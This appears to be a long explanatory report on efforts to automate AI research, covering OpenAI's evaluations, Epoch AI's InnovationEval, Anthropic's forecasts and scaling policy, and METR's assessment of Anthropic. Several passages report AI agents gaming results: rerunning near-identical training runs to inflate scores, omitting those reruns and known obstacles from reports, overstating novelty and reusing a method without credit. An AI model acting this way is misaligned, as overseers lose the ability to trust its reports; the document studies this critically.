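In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the five tests behind the rating. OpenAI labelled two of them "Initial Stage" and three "Secondary Stage".

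- Internal Research Debugging (initial): the model gets the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find the cause.
- KernelGen 1P (initial): the model writes a small program for an OpenAI chip, which must give the same output as an existing program but run faster.
- NanoGPT (secondary): the model tries to shorten the time it takes to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
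- PostTrainBench Lite (secondary): the model gives an already trained language model further training to make it better at a particular task, with a fixed allowance of time and compute.
- MLE-Bench Revised (secondary): the model builds a prediction system from competition data, and OpenAI ranks the results against reference solutions.

All five tests can be scored fairly mechanically. They are good tests of how an assistant handles clear problems, but they don't test whether a model can choose a promising problem or notice that an experiment answered the wrong question. Mowshowitz thought there were too few tests to give a full picture, but that they were good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model. He was struck by a very large jump on NanoGPT, and he pointed out that Astra and Sol scored close together on OpenAI's version of the capability index despite their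 different ratings.

Infobae reported that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. That is nearly the comparison in the framework's definition. The result is lopsided, but the group was small, and a preference can reflect convenience as much as output, since an agent is available at any hour and can be told to start again repeatedly.

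OpenAI's "High" rating is more credible than its claim to have met the intern target. OpenAI named the tests behind the rating, but it had named none in advance for the intern. The rating also brings obligations, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tightened containment for its internal training and evaluation. A company could announce an intern just to impress investors, without taking on any of this. The obligations reduce the incentive to exaggerate the rating but don't remove it, because the "High" label may impress investors too.

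The timing is also consistent with the two standards. When OpenAI announced the intern in September, it had not yet released a model at the High level. This is the expected order, since an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer.

Some of the other results in the system card complicate OpenAI's plan to delegate research. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. One danger OpenAI described is a research agent that alters evaluation results or misleads researchers about an experiment in a way that human reviewers miss. The five attempts at a three-day task help only if someone can identify the one that worked, which is harder when reports omit obstacles.

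### What outside researchers found

Epoch AI used a test called InnovationEval, described by Owen and Bye (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, to see whether agents could make a discovery of their own. The agents had to invent a post-training technique and show that it beat a strong existing method. The researchers then compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique recently published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

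The test required models that had never seen the SDPO paper. Epoch AI gave two such models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each and cut off their internet access. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. Each agent had to come up with an idea, implement it, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it knew about. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the gain. At 15%, if SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, Sol would have raised it to 51.5. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

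Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would score higher by chance, and their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the scores. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, while Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Both also described their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check everything the agents produced, which reduces the value of delegating research to the agents.

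InnovationEval tests harder work than OpenAI's definition of an intern requires, since an intern gets a well-defined task and some direction. It is closer to a test of the March 2028 target, and read that way, the 15% figure shows how much remains to be done. That figure comes from a single comparison with one human technique, and Owen and Bye presented the results as early. They added that progress had been exceptionally fast and that recent models scored far better than models would have a year before.

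Part of the study does bear on the intern target, though. While Epoch AI was finishing its work, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models only had to get an existing method working, which is much more like an intern's task than inventing one. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Even when the researchers gave Fable 5 the paper's text, it did not match the published gain. At least on this problem and without a person to steer them, agents have trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

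The writer Ramez Naam based his criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, on OpenAI's own figures for the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time on real work inside the company. He found that this length grew far more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts imply. These include AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and an extension of METR's chart of time horizons. Naam argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

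OpenAI's published rates suggest a more mixed picture. In March, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. By October, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. At these modest success rates, the length of tasks they could handle more than doubled in seven months, though the mix of delegated tasks may explain some of this. The slower growth Naam describes is at 80% reliability, where an agent has to avoid nearly every ordinary mistake.

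Both rates of growth can be right, and which one matters depends on how people use the agents. A researcher who can check results quickly may launch ten attempts and keep the best, so a rise in the success rate from 13% to 35% helps a lot. A researcher who wants to leave an agent alone for three days needs a success rate of around 80%, which on Naam's reading is still far off. OpenAI's definition of an intern fits the first use because it includes human direction, but its automated AI researcher would have to be reliable enough for the second.

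### OpenAI as its own examiner

Gear Live (2026) objected to the September claim because OpenAI had "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". The claim could still be true, but outsiders can learn little from the announcement alone. The definition included no success rate, so a company whose agents had fallen somewhat short could have made the same announcement.

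OpenAI's measurements are more informative. They include results that a company seeking only praise could have left out. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened in more than half of the successful longer tasks, and in November that agents succeeded at only a quarter of their inference coding. It also published data on how its computing power moved to other models while it restricted work on Astra. Employees can dispute these numbers and critics can use them, as Naam did. OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which makes it easier for other companies to publish comparable figures.

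OpenAI justified publishing by arguing that the public can't debate or govern automated research without knowing how far it has gone inside the laboratories. It called its measurements preliminary and hoped that early disclosure would encourage other companies to follow and lead to shared standards. It also argued that the law should require companies, including itself, to track and report progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). Imperfect figures from the company are better than none, since nobody outside it has access to the sessions.

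OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, a post about what businesses can now afford to do, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays as an example from the company's own team. The post uses the figure as part of a case for buying more AI, although a ratio of running time is weak evidence of research output. OpenAI can want both an informed public and more customers, but wanting customers gives it a reason to prefer impressive numbers.

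An outside check wouldn't need to expose much of OpenAI's research. The company could choose, say, 50 past projects that took skilled people two to four days, record how long each took, and give them to an agent with a fixed amount of human help. Researchers from another organisation could grade the results without knowing which came from people. METR has already done a study inside Anthropic, so a laboratory can let outsiders in. OpenAI has until March 2028 to arrange something similar for its automated researcher. Publishing the tasks and the pass mark beforehand would leave it much less room to decide afterwards what counts as success.

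## Anthropic's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

OpenAI announced what it would build and by when, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, whoever builds it. Its best-known forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the good AI could do. Amodei dislikes the term AGI, so he called the system he described "powerful AI" and summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

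### What the definition requires

Amodei's definition has six parts:

1. The system is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It can use everything available to a person who works at a computer, including audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and it does so with more skill than the most capable people.
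3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, and each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate on one.

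The list doesn't mention AI research, but a system that met it could do that work because it would excel at programming, mathematics and engineering and could work on a project for weeks. The definition is also much more demanding than OpenAI's target for March 2028. A system that completed large AI research projects but couldn't write good novels and knew little biology would meet OpenAI's target but not Amodei's definition.

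Amodei did not expect such a system to transform the world within days, because experiments on living cells take time, some data doesn't exist yet, and laws and habits change slowly. He explained this with an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it runs out of planes, and chips limit AI research in the same way.

### How the date moved

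In the 2024 essay, Amodei gave one sentence to when powerful AI would arrive, then set the question aside to discuss the five to ten years after that.

In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) answered a White House request for advice on a national AI plan, and it used the forecast's date to explain why the government should act quickly. It asked for tighter controls on chip exports, federal testing of AI models and 50 more gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, and it published a summary of the submission on its website. In January 2026 Amodei returned to the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of powerful AI.

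| Statement | When powerful AI might arrive | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | "there are also ways it could take much longer" |
| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | "Based on current research trajectories" |
| Anthropic, website summary, March 2025 | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | "we expect" |
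| Amodei, January 2026 | "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | "could also be considerably further out" |

The website summary is much firmer than the texts it draws on. Anthropic attributed the expectation to Amodei's essay, but he had written only that powerful AI could come that early. The summary also narrowed "2027" to "early 2027". The submission was firmer in one place, where Anthropic told officials that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning by January 2029.

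In January 2026 Amodei presented his estimate as a repeat of the one from 2024, although the earliest date had changed. In October 2024 the earliest arrival was the start of 2026, about 15 months away. Fifteen months later, it was still a year away, so anyone using the first essay as a countdown would have seen the date move back by about 12 months. That doesn't mean the first forecast failed, since "as early as" marks only the near end of a range.

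Amodei also became more confident. He wrote in 2026 that there was "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. He added in a footnote that many of its effects on society could take a few years longer.

His argument began with the scaling laws, the finding he and his cofounders had helped document that AI systems improve predictably as developers add compute and training tasks. The improvement had continued for a decade, and some of the best engineers he knew had handed over almost all their coding to AI. If the trend held, he argued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He expected progress would probably be even faster, because AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code and so sped up work on the next models. He thought AI might be only one to two years away from building its next generation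 by itself.

The second step is the weakest. Amodei wrote that AI gets better at essentially every cognitive skill "we are able to measure", but the conclusion covers essentially everything, including skills we can't measure. If benchmarks favour tidy tasks, as Naam argued, AI could keep improving on every test and still fall short of the definition.

### How the systems of late 2026 compare

By early December 2026, AI met parts of the definition in some subjects and missed other parts by a wide margin.

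AI has come closest to Amodei's standard in mathematics. Proving unsolved theorems was one of his examples of what powerful AI could do. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark described a case in his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 480* (2026). A start-up called Physical Superintelligence had used a system running on an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

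Physicists had a similar experience with TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. Its responses rejected some of the official answers as wrong, and when the experts checked those answers, they found errors in several of their own calculations. After the corrections, Astra had solved 49 of the 50 problems.

Other results are far from Nobel level. Humanity's Sixth Sense tests whether models can infer what a picture or video implies, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People score 93.1, while Astra, the highest-scoring model, scores 53.6.

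Models struggle with the second part of the definition, skilled use of a computer, when time matters. Realtime-Bench tests them on games and website tasks in which late actions fail. Astra had the highest pass rate, at 36%. When the clock was paused while models were thinking, success rates approached 70% or 80%. Models also often fail at running laboratories. In SciUniverse, a test on mostly automated laboratory equipment, the best model passed 45.3% of the tasks.

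Long tasks remain hard for AI models, although progress has been fast. ProgramBench gives a model a finished program and its documentation and asks it to rebuild the program from scratch. Every model scored 0% when the test came out in May 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 18.5%. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed or needed help on most research tasks of two to eight hours. Owen and Bye concluded from InnovationEval that AI was "far from automating AI R&D".

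The word "country" refers to the number of copies of the system. One million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 million people. That is about the number of scientists in the world, according to a UNESCO estimate that Clark quoted in a speech to the International Monetary Fund.

This comparison holds only if the copies lose no efficiency by working together. Clark also described an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that using ten times as many agents on one problem achieves about as much as giving a single agent three to five times as much computation. If that ratio held for each of the six tenfold steps from one agent to a million, a million agents on one problem would achieve about as much as a single agent with 700 to 16,000 times as much computation. Copies working on unrelated problems avoid this loss, so the country would be much better at running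 many projects than at speeding up one.

By Amodei's full definition, then, powerful AI has not arrived. Anthropic's 2025 submission set an easier standard. It required ability "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel Prize winners, while Amodei had required the AI to be smarter than them, and it left out the millions of copies and their speed. A single copy would be enough to meet the 2025 standard, though Anthropic still used the "country of geniuses" phrase. Amodei restored the full list in 2026. Whether the forecast is judged correct in 2027 could depend on which version is used, so it would help to choose one in advance.

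### Clark's odds on AI that builds its successor

Clark made a separate, narrower and more precise forecast in May 2026. He put the chance that an AI system could train a more powerful successor with no human involved at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, this implies about a 30% chance that the capability arrives in 2028 and a 40% chance that it arrives later or never.

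He based the case mainly on benchmark trends, including tests of how well models fix real software. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he expected the pace to "accelerate further". But he saw a gap in his argument, because AI had not yet shown transformative creativity. A system could write excellent code for experiments without being able to judge which experiments to run.

In October, Clark wrote in issue 476 of his newsletter that he now thought it "more likely we'll see full RSI become possible in 2027". He had previously favoured 2028. The blogger therandomarchivist, in *2027* (2026), dates the change to 12 October. Clark gave no new percentages, and the shift may be small. His May figures left at most 30% for 2027, against 30% for 2028, so moving a few points from 2028 to 2027 would be enough to make 2027 the more likely year.

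His reason was TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research that covers eight AI development tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model robust to hostile prompts. The model being tested receives a research problem, designs experiments, interprets the results and decides what to try next. P-Zero compared the models with 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

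Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a "compute multiplier" of 2.3 over the experts, meaning its choice of experiments was worth roughly 2.3 times as much computing power as theirs. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. If the result carries over to real laboratories, better choices would partly make up for a shortage of chips. But the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be slight.

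P-Zero also estimated that this kind of ability had doubled every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in a year, though the margin of error on the doubling time, 1.7 to 5 months, implies yearly growth of about 5-fold to more than 100-fold. TasteVal's other measure, the quality of the final result on a fixed budget, improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of 14.6 months according to therandomarchivist, or growth of about 1.8 times a year. The two measures can differ because additional compute usually brings diminishing gains in quality.

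TasteVal tests only part of what Clark was worried about. P-Zero's definition of research taste begins with picking interesting problems, but people supply the problem in the test. In November, some OpenAI researchers still found agents weak at picking problems. Agents also did much worse on InnovationEval, where they had to invent a technique, than on TasteVal. The two results are compatible because choosing good experiments for a given problem is easier than finding a new method, but a system that builds its successor alone would have to do both.

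Later tests that Clark covered had mixed results. *Import AI 482* (2026) describes one in which agents had to measure a material's thermal properties with a simulator that was sometimes wrong. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. This supports Clark's forecast, because noticing a fault in one's own instruments is a large part of scientific judgement. In FrontierML, agents get a small budget to build machine-learning systems for 21 tasks. With $200 per task, a human researcher gained 66.1 points and Opus 5.5 gained 58.8. The gap was larger at $10.

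Some forecasters outside the companies predict the same year. According to therandomarchivist, all six researchers at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, said in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They changed their estimate mainly because of METR's study of research inside Anthropic.

### A forecast that listeners hear as a deadline

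Amodei risks less by missing his forecast than OpenAI does by missing its target. If no powerful AI exists by January 2028, he will have misjudged the pace of a whole field, which his hedges allow for. Nobody at Anthropic has promised to deliver the system, so his forecast would also come true if Google built it.

Listeners don't always distinguish the forecast from a company target. Fortune (2026) kept the January essay's hedge, writing that powerful AI "may materialize" within one to two years. The January edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) left out the "decent chance" and told readers of Amodei's "strong belief" that within a year or two "we will face the stark reality" of the country of geniuses. A reader who knows that Amodei runs one of the companies closest to building such a system could easily take this as Anthropic's schedule.

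The audience has some reason to read Amodei's forecast as both a prediction and a sign of what Anthropic is preparing for. He directs thousands of people and a great many chips towards the outcome he predicts, so he can affect whether it happens.

Clark's percentages can be tested more fairly than Amodei's "could come as early as 2026", which can't be scored because it gives no probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. If AI can build its successor by the end of 2028, Clark's 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. If it can't, the forecast scores 0.6², or 0.36. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way. One forecast can't show whether Clark is a good forecaster, but a collection of them could.

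Even so, outsiders may struggle to tell whether Clark's forecast has come true. He wrote that full RSI would "become possible", so a company could have a system capable of it and still choose to keep people in charge. He told the IMF audience that laboratories would have to decide how much oversight to apply to AI-driven research and would need to be extremely careful. If they follow his advice, full RSI could become possible without anyone outside seeing an AI build its successor.

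### Marketing or warning

Some people regard these forecasts as advertising. *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, an EDRM commentary on the 2024 essay, mentions "cynics" who dismiss it as "just a sales pitch to raise more money". The commentator rejects that view but grants that money, fame and power play a part. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, alleged a political motive on X in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would suit it.

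The critics can point out that in its 2025 submission, alongside the forecast, Anthropic asked the government to buy AI systems quickly and help supply power for data centres, which would bring the company business or lower its costs. A prediction that AI will soon equal a nation of Nobel Prize winners also makes the companies nearest to building it look more valuable. But Anthropic also asked for federal testing of its own models, and said the law should require such tests if there was evidence of critical risks to national security.

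Amodei had anticipated the objection in 2024, when he wrote that AI companies that talk about the benefits of AI can sound like propagandists. He gave this as one reason Anthropic usually talked about risks. He described the 2026 essay as an attempt to "jolt people awake". In it he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought a competent security adviser would call this perhaps the most serious threat in a century. Clark similarly defends his own forecasts as an effort to tell the world what he sees. He also acknowledges the conflict of interest, describing himself as both narrating events in AI and helping to cause them.

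The forecast's frightening content doesn't show that it is sincere, because a warning that a product may be powerful enough to threaten nations is also a claim about how good the product is. The AI Futures Project's similar date is better evidence of sincerity, since its researchers have no model to sell. The hedges in Amodei's essays also count in his favour, because a footnote on how long the effects might take would add little to a sales pitch. The website summary counts against Anthropic, because it changed "could" to "will" in a document meant to influence policy.

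Amodei can both believe his forecast and profit from it, so his sincerity would be weak evidence that the date is right. An action against Anthropic's commercial interest, such as holding back its own models, would be stronger evidence that he believes the forecast. His call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down could lead to such an action.

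## Anthropic's measurements and thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, names abilities that would make a model more dangerous and describes the protections Anthropic intends to have ready when its models gain them. One of these is the ability to speed up AI research, which Amodei forecasts. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the faster recursive self-improvement runs, the less time Anthropic has to check that one model is safe before it helps to build the next.

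### From an entry-level researcher to a doubling of progress

In the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic gave two ways for a model to meet the threshold. The model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic defined that acceleration as two years of average progress, measured over 2018 to 2024, in a single year. It estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold would be roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year.

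In March 2025 Anthropic made these separate thresholds. If a model reached the first, Anthropic would need strong security against theft and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursued its own goals. The second would require stronger security.

The version in force since July 2026 concentrates on speed. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when two conditions hold:

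1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities to run twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

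The threshold depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose models gained 10 points a year on some index for two years and 16 in the third, all before AI helped much. Doubling the average rate of 12 would give a threshold of 24 points a year, while doubling the fastest sustained rate could give one as high as 32. The July wording is stricter about the baseline but looser about evidence, because the word "expects" allows Anthropic to cross the threshold before any finished model shows the doubling.

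In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

### "When AI builds itself"

In June 2026 Anthropic published much more of its internal data in *When AI builds itself*. Claude's share of merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared software, rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also found that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

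Another test, in which Claude has to make code run faster, relates more directly to research. Claude's best result went from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up in under a year, according to Gaugr. But this kind of test suits AI particularly well, because the model can try hundreds of changes, time each one, and keep those that help. Engineers have also presumably removed much of the waste from Anthropic's largest training runs already, which would leave less for Claude to find there.

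Anthropic also compared Claude's judgement with its researchers'. In research sessions, the best model's choice of next step beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. But picking the next step in a session that someone has already started is easier than deciding what to study, and Anthropic said people were still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends. Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points.

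In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, increased their output about fourfold.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, but still implies a large gain. He found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's effective output more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried. In a simple model, for example, code and the researcher's other work matter equally, and output grows with the square root of each. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

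The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same program, the true increase in code is fourfold and the gain falls to 2. Kwa also wrote that others at METR disagreed with him, and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

Anthropic described three possible futures in the essay, which The Decoder summarised. Progress might stall because of shortages of energy or chips, though Anthropic thought this unlikely. People might keep setting the direction while AI made them productive enough for a company of 100 to do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might improve itself without people. Anthropic thought it was on the second path.

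Even so, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier AI development that other countries and companies could verify. It argued that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported. Anthropic therefore used the June figures both to show how capable Claude was and as evidence that governments and rivals needed a way to slow development.

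### The index of September 2026

Merged code can be used to measure who wrote the software, but not who ran the research. In September Anthropic published an index that sorts its AI research and development work by level of autonomy, from work that people do to work that Claude does alone. Attention went to the fourth level, at which Claude "leads" the work and people supervise. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

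Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. They can rate far more tasks than people could, but a Claude model may overstate what another Claude model contributed. If the rater overstated Claude's share to the same degree in both months, the bias would affect the level more than the trend. For example, a rater that doubled Claude's share would turn a true 13% into 26%, but the true share would still have grown more than 25-fold from under half a percent.

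Outsiders can estimate how much the 26% of work that Claude leads could speed up research. If Claude did that work instantly and gave no other help, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The actual gain from that work is probably smaller, since Claude leads it but doesn't finish it instantly. A speedup above 1.35 times would also require Claude to help people with the other 74%.

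In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Benjamin Todd extended the trend and calculated that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. His calculation assumes that the remaining tasks resemble the ones Claude has already taken over.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. It invited METR to examine that claim, and four METR researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

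METR received test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and internal analyses of how much AI was speeding up research. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Its access was limited, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, but METR still saw far more than outsiders usually do. Three of the models had finished training between July and October and were stronger than any available to the public, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

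The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR drew one trend line through Anthropic's models up to October 2025 and another through the models since. The earlier line rises by about 15 points a year and the later one by about 29, according to a chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The later line is 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

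The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of estimating how hard the tests are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

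The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, Mythos, in 2026, and a bigger model can bring a one-off jump. If models gained their usual 15 points in a year plus a single jump of 14, they would gain 29 points that year and 15 the next. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only the public models could argue for such a jump, but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. After replotting METR's data, the forum user dprkay (2026) agreed in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump alone didn't fit. However, a jump combined with a line 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well, and that acceleration would fall short of a doubling.

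METR also listed reasons why its figure could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated models' effect on real work.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

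METR was confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute could not explain the acceleration, because that growth had not sped up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, and METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez reports that these causes could not explain why the acceleration lasted.

METR's estimate that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration in October 2026 is much less certain, and METR introduced it with "We guess". The percentage applies to the extra speed, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

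Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Staff also told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far, although METR saw signs that those would soon matter more. This fits the September index, in which Claude leads only a quarter of the work.

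Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued that the high self-reports might be roughly right. Her argument has three steps:

1. Training compute was growing at its usual rate, so better methods had to supply all the extra progress. If compute and methods had each contributed half of the old 15 points a year, methods would have to contribute 22.5 points instead of 7.5 to reach 30, or three times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
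2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If they matter equally and the number of chips doesn't jump, discoveries grow with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling the rate of discovery then requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Because discoveries keep getting harder, the gain must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the figure is around ten.

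She compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day outside. The result is most sensitive to the second step, because nobody knows how well labour can substitute for chips. The requirement would be only about 3 to 5 times if labour accounted for two-thirds of discovery and chips for one-third, but 8 to 27 times if labour accounted for one-third.

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived.

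### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR was allowed to say that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal.

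Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made the study harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

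His second reason is plausible, since a list of the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace would be valuable to every rival, but a company with a weak case could give the same reason. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) raised another concern, that METR can do this work only as long as companies let it in. METR takes no payment from the companies, but they give it access and free use of their models. The best answer to this concern is METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR wrote that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

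Naam's objection to forecasts based on benchmarks applies here too. He said little about Anthropic because the company had not published figures on real work as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR's study didn't provide them either. The public version relies mainly on AECI, an index built mostly from tasks with clear answers.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. It was published on 22 September, while METR was still working. The estimates then rose quickly.

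| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimated pace, compared with before | Verdict on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times, as Mowshowitz reads it | No sustained doubling |
| Before 5 November | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times | |
| 5 November | METR's study | 1.9 times | Cotra: already crossed |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
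| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | | Met, judging by expected future models |

The September card and METR's study conflict less than they appear to. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models. One of those models finished training only in September or October, so the Opus card probably couldn't have accounted for it. A pace of 1.5 times in September is also within the lower end of METR's interval.

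Whether 1.9 counts as a doubling depends on how strictly one reads the policy. Cotra reads it as requiring the total pace to double, with AI as a plausible cause, which METR's findings roughly satisfy. A stricter reading could require AI's contribution alone to double the pace, and 1.7 falls short of that. The bar would also be higher if Anthropic had sustained a faster pace in some earlier period, before AI helped much, than in METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025.

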